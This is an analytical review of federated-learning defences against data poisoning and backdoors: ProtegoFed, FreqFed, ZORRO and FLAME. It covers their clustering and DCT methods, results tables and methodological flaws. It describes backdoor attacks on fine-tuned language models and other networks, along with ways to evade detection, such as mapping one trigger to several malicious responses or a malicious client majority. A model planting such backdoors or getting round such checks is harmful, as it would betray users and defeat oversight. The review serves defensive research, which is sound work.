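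ProtegoFed lets clients share a description of what clean data looks like without sharing the data. It runs once, before training:

1. Each client computes one gradient per example and applies a two-dimensional DCT. It then uses UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, to reduce each result to two numbers.
2. The client clusters its examples with two algorithms and keeps the result whose clusters are better separated. If neither result separates the examples well, it treats all its data as clean. Otherwise it assumes for now that the largest cluster is clean.
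3. The client sends the server the average of that cluster's DCT coefficients, called a centroid. The server clusters the centroids from all the clients, averages those in the largest group and sends this global centroid back.
4. Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as an extra point and clusters again. It keeps the examples that fall in the same cluster as the global centroid and discards the rest.

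The last step can correct errors at a client whose data is mostly poisoned. Such a client first classifies its poisoned examples as clean, but the global centroid should fall among its clean examples.

ProtegoFed's gradients also have far fewer entries than GraCeFul's. The clients train the model by low-rank adaptation, in which the added weights are the product of two small matrices, $BA$. ProtegoFed uses only the gradient of one $B$ matrix in the last layer, which has 16,384 entries, while GraCeFul uses the gradient of the output layer, which has 131 million. The gradient of $A$ would be useless at this stage because it equals $B^{\mathsf T}$ times another matrix, and $B$ is zero before training. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, only about 8% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, which is no better than chance.

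The DCT probably contributes nothing. Zhao's group use the orthonormal version, which preserves the distances between points, and unlike GraCeFul they keep all the coefficients. UMAP works from those distances, so untransformed gradients should give the same result, apart from UMAP's random variation.

### ProtegoFed's results

The main tests split each of four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of each client's data. The table gives attack success rates for the rare-word trigger on all four datasets, and for a biblical writing style on CoQA.

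| Dataset and trigger | No defence | FreqFed | GraCeFul on each client | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, rare words | 98.1% | 98.2% | 79.7% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA, rare words | 78.2% | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CoQA, rare words | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| NQ, rare words | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| CoQA, biblical style | 99.8% | 99.4% | 93.8% | 0% |

FreqFed looks for clients whose updates differ from the majority, so it fails when every client has the same share of poisoned data and there is no clean majority to compare with. Fereidooni and colleagues did not design it for this setting.

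ProtegoFed reduced attack success to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, although these tests, like GraCeFul's, count an attack as successful only if the output exactly matches the attacker's response. In 15 of the 16 tests, it found at least 99.4% of the poisoned examples, and at most 12% of the examples it discarded were clean. The exception was a two-word trigger on WebQA, for which the paper gives two sets of figures. The results table reports that ProtegoFed found 92.0% of the poisoned examples and that about a quarter of the discarded examples were clean, while the text reports 99.1% and about a third.

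When the data contained no poison, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This is a practical improvement because GraCeFul cannot classify a dataset as clean. The screening took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

The global centroid mattered most when poison was unevenly spread across clients. In one test where some clients had mostly poisoned data, clients found only about half the poison without the global centroid, but at least 98% on every dataset with it. They also discarded more clean data when they used it, and on NQ nearly half of the discarded examples were clean.

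In a harder test, 40% of the clients had mostly clean data. The other 60% were split into two equal groups, and a different attacker had poisoned 70% of the data in each. The detection rate was 11.1% without the global centroid and 98.8% with it. The method succeeded because the two attacks produced different gradients, which left the clean centroids as the largest group. If one attacker had poisoned both groups in the same way, the poisoned centroids would probably have formed the largest group, and the clients would have discarded their clean data.

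Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade the method, in which one trigger led to four different malicious responses. The detection rate fell to 62.0%, compared with 100% for every ordinary attack on the same dataset, which supports the earlier suspicion that gradient clustering relies on poisoned responses being nearly identical. The attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without a defence, and the researchers conclude that an attacker cannot easily be both effective and hard to detect. One attack is limited evidence for that conclusion, and the exact-match measure may have missed cases in which the model gave one of the other three malicious responses.

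### What ProtegoFed has to trust

ProtegoFed sends no training examples to the server, but each client does send centroids computed from its examples' gradients. Zhao's group point out that a centroid does not correspond to any real example. However, the server can recover the average gradient exactly from a centroid, because the DCT is invertible. Averaging over many examples should make it difficult to reconstruct any of them, but the paper reports no attempt to do so. The server also has to see each client's centroid separately, which ordinary secure aggregation would prevent.

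Like Fereidooni's group, Zhao and colleagues write that Zeng's image detector needs data with triggers and is therefore unsuitable for federated learning. Their own assumptions weaken this objection, because if the clients are honest, those that hold images could run the detector on their own data.

Whether the clients are honest matters more than which detector they use. Zhao's group also tested malicious clients that skipped the filtering, trained on poisoned data and sent the centroids of their poisoned examples to the server. When 40% of the clients were malicious, the honest clients still found at least 99.49% of the poisoned examples in their own data. But cleaning that data doesn't change the updates that the malicious clients send. Zhao's group therefore added FreqFed on the server to filter those updates, and reports that the combination removed the backdoor.

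## Filtering client updates by their low-frequency coefficients

In each round, FreqFed groups clients whose weights have similar low-frequency coefficients and averages only the weights from the largest group. Fereidooni and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The method depends on this assumption because the largest group could otherwise be malicious.

### The steps of FreqFed

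1. The clients train the current model and return their weights, as in ordinary federated learning.
2. The server arranges each client's weights as a square matrix and applies the two-dimensional DCT, which gives a matrix of coefficients of the same size.
3. It keeps the coefficient in row $i$ and column $j$, counting from zero, if $i+j \le N/2$, where $N$ is the side length of the matrix.
4. It computes the cosine distance between the remaining coefficients of every pair of clients.
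5. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN uses these distances to sort the clients into groups.
6. The server averages the weights of the clients in the largest group to get the next model.

The coefficients that remain after step 3 form a triangle in the corner of the matrix that contains the lowest frequencies. Its two short sides are half as long as the matrix, so it covers about one eighth of the coefficients. For the CIFAR-10 network, whose 2.7 million weights fill a square of about 1,643 by 1,643, FreqFed would keep about 338,000 coefficients. The truncation affects only which clients the server accepts. The server averages the original weights, so the new model loses no detail.

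The algorithm as printed weights every accepted client equally, although the text describes ordinary federated averaging, which weights clients by their number of examples. Equal weighting would be safer, since a malicious client could exaggerate that number.

The algorithm also transforms each client's full weights, not the change the client made to them. All clients in a round start from the same model, so their weights point in almost the same direction and the cosine distances are tiny. For two vectors $x$ and $y$ of equal length,

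$$1-\cos(x,y) = \frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\|x\|^2}.$$

The shared starting point cancels out of $x-y$, leaving the difference between the two clients' changes. The distance therefore depends on the size of the changes as well as their direction. Suppose the starting weights have length 100, and two clients make changes of length 5 at right angles to the starting weights and to each other. The cosine distance between their full weights is 0.0025. If one client makes its change ten times as large, that distance rises to about 0.107, while the cosine distance between the changes is 1 in both cases. An attacker who enlarges a malicious change to dominate the average also increases its distance from the honest clients.

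### How HDBSCAN finds groups

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups. It first measures how crowded the area around each point is. The core distance of a point is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, for some small $m$. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance $d(a,b)$ between two points with

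$$d^*(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\},$$

which moves isolated points farther away and changes little in dense areas.

Next, HDBSCAN links all pairs of points that are closer than some threshold and gradually lowers the threshold, so that the points break up into smaller and smaller groups. It counts a split only if both parts have at least a chosen minimum size. If a group loses fewer points than that, HDBSCAN treats the rest as the same group and the lost points as noise. It returns the groups that lasted longest as the threshold fell.

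Suppose the updates from seven honest clients are about 0.2 apart, those from three malicious clients are about 0.05 apart, and the two sets are 0.6 apart. All ten updates are in one group until the threshold falls below 0.6, when they split into groups of seven and three. With a minimum group size of three, HDBSCAN returns both groups, and the server averages the updates in the group of seven.

This clustering method suits a server that does not know how many attacks there are. It can put two attackers who plant different backdoors into separate groups, and it labels a client that sends random weights as noise. GraCeFul's clustering, by contrast, always produces two groups.

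The paper does not give the minimum cluster size or any other HDBSCAN setting, and these settings can matter even when there is no attack. By default, a widely used Python implementation never puts all the points in one cluster. If all the clients are honest, it either splits them or labels them all as noise, so the server needs a rule for each case.

### Missing details

A network's weights come in layers of different shapes, and *FreqFed* does not explain how to arrange them into one square matrix or link to any code. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with three of the same authors, arranges all the weights under inspection into one square matrix whose side is the square root of their number, rounded up. If *FreqFed* does the same, one row can contain weights from two layers, and vertical neighbours in the CIFAR-10 matrix are about 1,643 places apart in the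 original list. A different arrangement could therefore change the distances that remain after truncation.

The formula in the FreqFed paper also scales coefficients differently from the orthonormal DCT. For an $M \times N$ matrix, it multiplies the coefficient at frequencies $(k, l)$ by $c_1c_2$, where $c_1$ is $\sqrt{2/(MN)}$ for $k=0$ and 1 for every other $k$, and $c_2$ follows the same rule for $l$. The table compares the two scalings for a square matrix.

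| Coefficients | Orthonormal factor | Printed factor | Printed divided by orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=l=0$ | $1/N$ | $2/N^2$ | $2/N$ |
| Only one of $k$, $l$ is zero | $\sqrt{2}/N$ | $\sqrt{2}/N$ | 1 |
| Neither is zero | $2/N$ | 1 | $N/2$ |

With $N$ at about 1,643, the printed formula makes most coefficients about 820 times too large relative to those in the first row and column. The first row and column, which contain some of the slowest waves, would then have almost no influence on the cosine distance. The formula is probably a misprint, since standard software offers the orthonormal version, but the paper does not specify which version the experiments used.

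### Why FreqFed keeps the low frequencies

Fereidooni's group use low frequencies for two reasons taken from earlier work, one of which is that most of the energy in a network's weights is in the low-frequency coefficients. As with pixels, this is true only if neighbouring values are similar, so *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reorders the weights before applying the DCT. FreqFed does not reorder them.

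The other reason is spectral bias. In their conference talk, Fereidooni and colleagues say that low frequencies represent a model's main behaviour and that high frequencies change mostly after training has converged. A backdoor requires the model to learn an association that clean data does not contain, so they expect it to shift energy among the low-frequency coefficients of the weights. But spectral bias concerns how a model's output varies with its input, while the DCT in FreqFed measures how weights vary along a matrix. The argument needs a link between the two that the paper does not provide.

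### How the researchers tested FreqFed

The experiments cover nine datasets and several kinds of network.

| Task | Dataset | Model | Weights | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet-18 | 2.7 million | 49% (untargeted), 30% (backdoors) |
| Reading digits | MNIST | Convolutional network | 431,000 | 49% |
| Reading letters and digits | EMNIST | LeNet | 66,000 | 49% |
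| Predicting the next word | Reddit posts | LSTM | 20 million | 25% |
| Detecting network intrusions | Traffic from household devices | GRU | 507,000 | 10% to 60% |
| Verifying speakers | TIMIT | LSTM | 12 million | 20% to 49% |
| Classifying graphs | PROTEINS, NCI1, D&D | Five graph networks | 101,000 to 106,000 | 49% |

Honest clients rarely have identical data, so a filter that rejects unusual updates may reject honest clients with unusual data. To control how much the clients' data differed in the image tests, the researchers assigned each client a main class. At a mixing rate of 0.7, a client takes 70% of its images from the whole dataset and 30% from its main class. At a rate of 0, all its images come from its main class. They used 0.7 for untargeted poisoning and 0.9 for the main backdoor tests. The Reddit data naturally differs between clients because each client has a single user's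 posts.

The paper does not give the number of clients. In its algorithm, every client takes part in every round, but many federated systems select a random sample. Sampling makes it harder to keep malicious clients under the limit of one half in every round. If 49% of a large population is malicious and the server selects 20 clients per round, malicious clients will be a majority in about 38% of rounds.

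### Results on untargeted poisoning

Besides the random labels and arbitrary weights described earlier, Fereidooni et al. tested an optimised attack that maximises the model's error while staying within a set distance of honest models. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Attack | Dataset | No attack | No defence | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 35.8% | 77.1% |
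| Random labels | MNIST | 98.6% | 50.8% | 97.8% |
| Random labels | EMNIST | 81.3% | 13.4% | 81.2% |
| Arbitrary weights | CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| Arbitrary weights | MNIST | 98.7% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Arbitrary weights | EMNIST | 81.4% | 23.1% | 81.2% |
| Optimised | CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 10.0% | 77.1% |
| Optimised | MNIST | 98.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |
| Optimised | EMNIST | 81.4% | 4.9% | 81.3% |

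With no defence, the optimised attack left the CIFAR-10 model no better than guessing among ten classes. With FreqFed, accuracy never fell more than 0.8 points below its level without an attack. Arbitrary weights are the easiest of the three attacks to detect because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to almost all other vectors, including one another. The optimised attack is a more demanding test because it limits how far malicious models are from honest ones.

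FreqFed also withstood the optimised attack when each client had images of only one class, with accuracy of about 75%. This is surprising because one might expect clients that train on completely different images to send very different updates.

### Results on CIFAR-10 backdoors

In the backdoor tests, 30% of the clients were malicious and had poisoned half of their data. Most attacks used a pattern of bright pixels as the trigger. The semantic attack's trigger is a feature that some photographs already have, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any images. In this attack, the model classifies cars in front of a striped background as birds. The edge-case attack targets rare kinds of images that honest clients are unlikely to have. In the distributed attack, several malicious clients each plant part of one trigger.

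| Attack | Attack success: no attack | No defence | FreqFed | Accuracy: no attack | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Pixel pattern (3DFed) | 9.9% | 94.6% | 10.4% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Semantic | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Edge-case | 4.2% | 73.4% | 4.1% | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| Several pixel patterns | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 91.5% |
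| Distributed pixel pattern | 0.4% | 93.8% | 0.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% |

For three of the attacks, the measured success rate is above zero even for a clean model. In the edge-case and distributed tests, the clean model sometimes misclassifies an image as the attacker's label. The 3DFed rate is the 9.9% explained earlier, which comes mostly from ships that the model labels correctly. In all three cases, FreqFed brought the rate back to within half a percentage point of the clean model's.

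In further tests with the pixel pattern, attack success stayed at 0% for every share of malicious clients below one half and every share of poisoned data that the researchers tried. Greater skew in the clients' data did not weaken the defence either, even when each client had data from only one class.

### Results on text, network traffic, speech and graphs

In the Reddit experiments, the attacker wanted the model to continue a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as completing "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". One attack, constrain-and-scale, trains the malicious model to stay close to honest ones while it learns the backdoor. Another, Neurotoxin, changes weights that honest clients are unlikely to alter, so that later training does not erase the backdoor. Fereidooni and colleagues report that both attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 0% of the time with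 FreqFed. Accuracy matched that of an unattacked model, at 22.6% in one test and 19.8% in the other. These figures are low because the model has to choose among 50,000 words.

In the network-traffic test, the attacker tried to make an intrusion detector for household devices overlook the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Without a defence, the detector missed an average of 98.5% of the botnet's packets across 12 types of device. With FreqFed, it missed none. Accuracy on other traffic was 97.6% without the defence and 98.3% with it.

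For speaker verification, the trigger was quiet noise at a single frequency. The attack success rate was 82.2% to 86.5% when malicious clients only poisoned their data, and at least 99.7% when they also manipulated their models. FreqFed reduced the rate to 0% in all six tests and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Fereidooni's group suggest that the low-frequency trigger makes the low-frequency coefficients of the weights more distinctive, but this confuses the frequency of a sound with the frequency of variation along a matrix of weights. A low-frequency sound need not produce slow variation in the weights, and the experiments do not compare low-pitched with high-pitched triggers.

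The last tests used graphs that represent proteins or chemical compounds, with a small subgraph as the trigger. Across 15 combinations of dataset and model, the attack success rate without a defense ranged from 65.3% to 100%. With FreqFed, it was always 0%, and accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of the unattacked model.

Some of these zeros are hard to explain. Each graph dataset has two classes, so a clean model that misclassifies a triggered graph from the non-target class gives it the attacker's label. Yet the paper reports 0.0% attack success without an attack for all 15 models, whose accuracies ranged from 51.1% to 94.1%. All their errors would have to be on graphs from the attacker's target class. The researchers may have counted only graphs that a clean model classifies correctly, but they describe no such step. The fall from at least 65.3% to zero is still far too large for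 a counting rule to explain.

### FreqFed's detection rates

The paper evaluates the final model but does not report how many malicious clients FreqFed caught. In their talk, the researchers report a 100% detection rate and a 0% false positive rate for every attack they list. If those rates are correct, HDBSCAN put all the honest clients in one group each time, and the server discarded none of their updates.

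Several accuracies in the talk differ from those in the paper. For random labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy with FreqFed is 81.9% in the talk and 77.1% in the paper. For the edge-case backdoor, it is 80.1% in the talk and 86.0% in the paper. The perfect detection rates may therefore come from different runs. Neither source reports how much results vary between runs or how long the filtering takes.

### ZORRO and split learning

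FreqFed compares the updates of many clients that started from the same model. Sheybani and Rieger's group designed ZORRO for split learning, which produces no such set of updates. In split learning, each client holds only the first and last layers of the network, and the server holds the middle layers. The client runs an image through the first layers and sends the result to the server, which runs the middle layers and sends its result back. The client then runs the last layers and compares the output with the correct label, so neither images nor labels leave the client. After training on its own data, the client passes its layers to the next client.

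This arrangement helps devices that are too weak to train a whole network. For the main CIFAR-10 model, a client has 14,666 weights and the server about 11.2 million. But a malicious client can plant a backdoor in the layers it passes on, and the server cannot inspect those layers because it never receives them. In ZORRO, the clients have to check the layers themselves.

Each client receives three recent versions of the client-side layers, the changes that produced them, and a recommendation of which version to continue from. It trains the recommended version, which makes four, and computes a risk score for each:

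$$s = \sum_{u+v<N/2} |D_{uv}|.$$

Here $D$ is the two-dimensional DCT of the change in the weights, and the sum covers almost the same triangle of coefficients as in FreqFed. This sum of absolute values is an L1 norm. Sheybani and colleagues expect poisoned changes to have high scores because a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so the malicious client has to change the weights more.

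The client first multiplies the newest version's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest version's by 0.7, so that training moves forward. It then deletes the version with the highest adjusted score and recommends the one with the lowest to the next client. Suppose the three earlier versions have scores of 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest. The oldest version's adjusted score is then 14.3. If the new version scores 12, its adjusted score is 8.4, so the client deletes the oldest version and the next client trains from the new one. A poisoned version with a score of 30 would have an adjusted score of 21, and the client would delete it. But a poisoned version with a score of 15 would have an adjusted score of 10.5, the lowest of the four, and the next client would train from it.

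The choice of 0.7 as the factor strongly affects the results. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 3.2% with a factor of 0.7 and 34.9% with 0.5. With a factor of 1, which means no adjustment, no attack succeeded, but accuracy fell to 23.6% because clients kept returning to old versions.

Another experiment replaced the L1 norm with cosine distance and with Euclidean length. Attack success was 80.4% with cosine distance, the same as without a defence, and 2.7% with Euclidean length, slightly lower than with the L1 norm. The useful information is therefore mostly in the size of the change, not its direction. An orthonormal DCT preserves Euclidean length, so the Euclidean version differs from measuring the change directly only because it drops the higher-frequency coefficients. The paper does not test ZORRO without the DCT, so its results do not show that low frequencies are more revealing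 than the size of the whole change.

### Proving that a client ran the check

A server that asks clients to check themselves usually cannot verify that they did. ZORRO addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Before the proof, the server holds a hash of each version, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The client then proves that it scored the versions matching these hashes, computed the scores correctly, and deleted and recommended the right versions.

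The server and the next client both verify the proof, so a malicious client gains nothing by colluding with the next one. If the malicious client cheats on the check, the proof fails and the server can identify which client to exclude. If it runs the check correctly, it will probably have to delete its own poisoned version. The proof hides the weights from the server, but the next client still receives the remaining versions in full.

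A valid proof guarantees only the check, not that the client trained on clean data or that the score reliably indicates poisoning.

Computing a DCT inside such a proof is slow, so ZORRO verifies the result instead. The transform of a matrix $M$ is $D = CMC^{\mathsf T}$, where $C$ is the fixed matrix of cosine waves. The verifier chooses a random vector $r$, and the client proves that

$$Dr = C\big(M(C^{\mathsf T}r)\big).$$

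This always holds if $D$ is correct and holds with only a small probability if $D$ is wrong. Repeating the check reduces that probability further. The check is faster than recomputing $D$ because it multiplies matrices by vectors instead of by other matrices. For the largest client-side model in the experiments, with about 419,000 weights, multiplying the matrices directly takes about 544 million multiplications, while one check takes about 1.7 million. Sheybani's group found the check about 100 times faster in practice.

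### ZORRO's results

In the standard test, two of ten clients were malicious and had poisoned 75% of their data. Tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet used 100 clients. Each result was averaged over three runs. Honest clients had trained the model for three rounds before the attack began.

| Dataset | Attack success: no attack | No defence | ZORRO | Accuracy: no attack | ZORRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
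| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 93.3% | 4.5% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| MNIST | 0.2% | 100% | 37.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.2% | 100% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Forest Cover Type | 0.0% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 66.4% | 66.9% |

According to the abstract, ZORRO reduces attack success to less than 6%, but this is not true of MNIST, where attack success was 100% in one of the three runs even though ZORRO had deleted every poisoned version. The researchers suspected that a clean model might give the attacker's label by chance. MNIST digits are always in the middle of a black background, so a white rectangle in the corner is unlike anything in the training images. The researchers trained three clean models, and each gave a single label to every image with the rectangle, whatever the digit, but the label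 differed from model to model. With ten possible labels, the chance that at least one of three runs will match the attacker's choice is about 27%. This explanation is convincing, and it shows that attack success can be misleading when the trigger also changes a clean model's predictions.

On CIFAR-10, attack success with ZORRO was between 2.2% and 5.6% across six networks, and it stayed low with up to 1,000 clients. With strongly skewed data, at a mixing rate of 0.4, attack success was 2.8%. Accuracy was 36.2%, almost exactly that of a hypothetical defence that always knows which versions are poisoned. Without a defence, attack success was 58.4% and accuracy was 17.9%.

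On Fashion-MNIST, ZORRO deleted a poisoned version only 58.8% of the time when one was available, but attack success was still only 1.4%. A poisoned version in the list does no harm unless a client recommends it, and even then, later honest training can weaken the backdoor.

ZORRO scores each version separately, so it does not need an honest majority. The list must start with at least one clean version, which can be a model that honest clients have already trained. If no such model exists, every client trains once from the same random model, and the last client scores all the results and recommends one.

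### The cost of the proofs

The proof adds less than ten seconds per client when the client-side layers have a million weights, and it requires less than 200 megabytes of communication for up to ten million weights. With the largest model in the experiments, ZORRO used at most 943 megabytes of memory. Training that kind of model on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, took about 860 megabytes. The proof starts only after training has finished, so a client doesn't need both amounts at once.

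The ten-second figure is less useful than it seems, because Sheybani's group timed the proofs on a powerful server with up to 100 threads, not on a Raspberry Pi or a phone. Weak devices like these are the main reason for using split learning. Clients also train one after another, so a ten-second delay for each would add almost three hours to a single pass through 1,000 clients.

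## What the transform adds to comparing weights directly

FreqFed groups clients by the cosine distances between their low-frequency coefficients. A server can also compute cosine distances between the weights themselves, as an earlier backdoor defence, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), does. FreqFed's results are therefore evidence for the DCT only if the transform changes the distances in a useful way.

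### The full transform preserves every distance

As shown earlier, an orthonormal DCT preserves the cosine distance between any two vectors. The two-dimensional version does too, because it applies the same transform to the weight matrix's rows and then its columns. HDBSCAN uses only these distances, so if FreqFed kept all the coefficients, the groups would be the same as for the untransformed weights. If the DCT is orthonormal, any change in FreqFed's clustering must therefore come from discarding coefficients.

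Two updates with four weights each, A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1), show how large that change can be.

| Update | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1.85 | 0 | −0.77 |
| B = (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.85 |
| B reordered = (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.85 |

A and B are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. It is still 1 after the full DCT, because the products 1.85 × 0.77 and −0.77 × 1.85 cancel. If the server keeps only the first two coefficients, A becomes (0, 1.85) and B becomes (0, 0.77). These point in the same direction, so the distance drops to 0 and can't distinguish the two clients.

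Now suppose the clients send the same weights, but the server lists them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3 for both updates. A stays the same and B becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). The distance between the full vectors is still 1, but the truncated vectors are (0, 1.85) and (0, −0.77), which point in opposite directions, so their distance is 2.

Four weights can be ordered in 24 ways. The truncated distance is 0 in four of these orders and 2 in another four. In the remaining 16 it is undefined, because one of the updates has no energy in the first two coefficients.

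### Why the order of neurons is arbitrary

The order of a network's weights follows the numbering of its neurons, which has no effect on what the network computes. A layer of hidden neurons contributes a sum to the next layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x),$$

where $u_j$ contains the weights into neuron $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Renumbering the neurons, along with their weights, only changes the order of the terms. Training usually starts from random weights that software draws from the same distribution for every neuron in a layer, so there is no reason for neuron 17 to become more like neuron 18 than like neuron 300.

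In federated learning, all clients start a round from the same model. Each neuron therefore begins with the same weights on every client, and the server can compare the clients position by position. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this when they list every model's weights in one fixed order. If a client renumbered its neurons before sending its model back, the model would make the same predictions, but its weights would look very different from the other clients' weights.

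All clients start from the same model, so a given position in the weight vector corresponds to the same parameter in every client. Cosine distance between untransformed weights requires only this correspondence. Keeping only the low-frequency components also requires neighbouring positions within one client to be related, and starting from the same model does not make them related.

Some neighbouring weights are related for other reasons. A convolutional filter slides over an image, so the positions of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter are meaningful, and the layers have a natural order. But vertical neighbours in FreqFed's square matrix are probably far apart in the original list of weights and often have nothing to do with each other.

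### What truncation does to weights in arbitrary order

Consider the weights from one input to all the neurons of a layer. If the numbering is arbitrary, every pair of these weights should have the same correlation $\rho$, averaged over many training runs, and every weight the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The expected energy of each coefficient along this row is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_k^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho) \qquad \text{for every } k\ge 1.$$

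This follows because the entries of every cosine wave except the flat one add up to zero. The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so slow waves have no more energy on average than fast ones. Only $X_0$, which measures the average of the row, can differ.

For a large model, keeping only the low-frequency coefficients would then work much like sampling the coefficients at random, as it may in GraCeFul. When two clients' weights are nearly parallel, as they are after a round of training, a distance computed from $m$ such coefficients has a relative error of about $2/\sqrt m$. FreqFed would keep about 338,000 coefficients for the CIFAR-10 network, so its distances would typically be within about 0.3% of those computed from all the coefficients. This estimate assumes that no small group of weights dominates the differences between clients, and it ignores the coefficient for the overall average.

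The large jumps in the four-weight example are therefore unlikely in a model with millions of arbitrarily ordered weights, and FreqFed would produce almost the same distances as a direct comparison. Truncation would still reduce the computation for each comparison by a factor of about eight, but it would not help to separate malicious clients from honest ones. If the order has some structure, truncation can change the distances more, and whether this helps depends on how the software lays out the weights.

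### Three meanings of "frequency"

FreqFed gives two reasons for keeping low frequencies. One is spectral bias, which involves a different kind of frequency from the one FreqFed measures. The literature uses "frequency" to mean at least three things.

| Kind of frequency | What varies | Along what |
|---|---|---|
| Image frequency | Brightness | Neighbouring pixels |
| Response frequency | The network's output | Changes in its input |
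| Weight frequency | The values of the weights | Neighbouring positions in an array |

*Frequency Principle* (2019) defines spectral bias in terms of response frequency and explicitly excludes image frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) describes research on both kinds of frequency and reports that networks tend to learn low frequencies first in both cases. Neither kind of frequency refers to positions in a weight array.

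Fereidooni and colleagues cite two papers for the bias: the sine-wave study by Rahaman and colleagues, and *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* by Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018). Xu, Zhang and Xiao trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured how the output varied along the direction in which the training images differ most. This direction is a line through the space of possible images, so the result is about response frequency.

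Such results don't carry over to weights, because the frequencies of a weight row depend on how the neurons are numbered. Suppose a small network has four hidden neurons with outgoing weights (1, 1, −1, −1). The first two DCT coefficients of this row account for 85% of its energy. If the neurons are renumbered so that the row becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), the first two coefficients account for only 15%. The network computes the same function in both cases, so its response frequencies are the same. Spectral bias alone therefore doesn't imply that weights have most of their energy at low frequencies, or that a backdoor changes those frequencies in particular.

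Later papers have nevertheless combined response frequency and weight frequency. Wu and colleagues motivate GraCeFul with their earlier finding that backdoors have low response frequencies, and also cite FreqFed as empirical evidence that the weights of clean and backdoored clients diverge during training. Zhao and colleagues list spectral bias, FreqFed and GraCeFul under one heading on frequency analysis of models, and say these findings inspired ProtegoFed. FreqFed made the step from response frequency to weight frequency as an intuition, and neither later paper gives an argument for it.

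### Direct evidence on the frequencies of weights

Even without support from spectral bias, weights might have most of their energy at low frequencies. That would be easy to check. FreqFed keeps about one eighth of the coefficients, so if the order of the weights is arbitrary, these should contain about 12.5% of the energy, apart from the effect of the overall average. A much higher share would show that the order has structure. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report this share for any of their models. They cite two earlier papers for the energy claim, one of them on compressing convolutional networks, whose small filters do have a meaningful layout.

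One of the attack experiments by Fereidooni's group comes closer to direct evidence. The attacker tried to force the backdoor into the high frequencies by replacing the malicious model's low-frequency coefficients with those of a clean model after every pass through the training data. The attack success rate was 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the server had no defence. The group concludes that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor without changing the low frequencies.

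If a backdoor were spread evenly over all the coefficients, resetting a small share of them should leave most of it in place, so this result favours their view. But the experiment has no comparison in which the attacker resets the same number of randomly chosen coefficients. The procedure may also have damaged the models in other ways, since accuracy on MNIST without a defence fell from 96.8% to 83.9%. They also report that the inverse DCT disturbs the low frequencies again because it relies on approximations. An orthonormal DCT is exactly invertible apart from rounding errors, so a noticeable disturbance would suggest a problem with the implementation.

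*FedFFT* (2026) filters frequencies in weight space for a different purpose. It builds on a training method that repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that increases the error, to find solutions that tolerate small changes. These nudges differ between clients that have different data. Suppressing the low-frequency part of the nudges made them cluster more tightly across clients, which might mean that much of the difference between clients was at low frequencies.

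However, removing coefficients cannot increase the straight-line distance between two vectors and usually reduces it, so some of the extra compactness would appear whichever coefficients the method removed. The published plots of the nudges also show the first convolutional layer, whose filters operate directly on pixels and so have more spatial structure than most weights. The clients in this experiment were honest, so it provides no evidence about backdoors.

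### How FLAME compares weights

Like FreqFed, FLAME computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and clusters the clients with HDBSCAN, but it skips the DCT. It also sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the clients, so at most one cluster can form, and the server treats every client outside it as an outlier. Nguyen and colleagues chose this rule because a method that always makes two clusters can put malicious and honest clients together when several attackers plant different backdoors.

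They do not expect clustering to catch everything. An attacker can make a very large change in an ordinary direction, so the server also limits the length of each accepted change. If $G$ is the model at the start of the round, client $i$ has changed it by a distance $e_i = \|W_i-G\|$, and $S$ is the median of these distances over all clients, the server replaces $W_i$ with

$$W_i' = G + (W_i-G)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{S}{e_i}\right).$$

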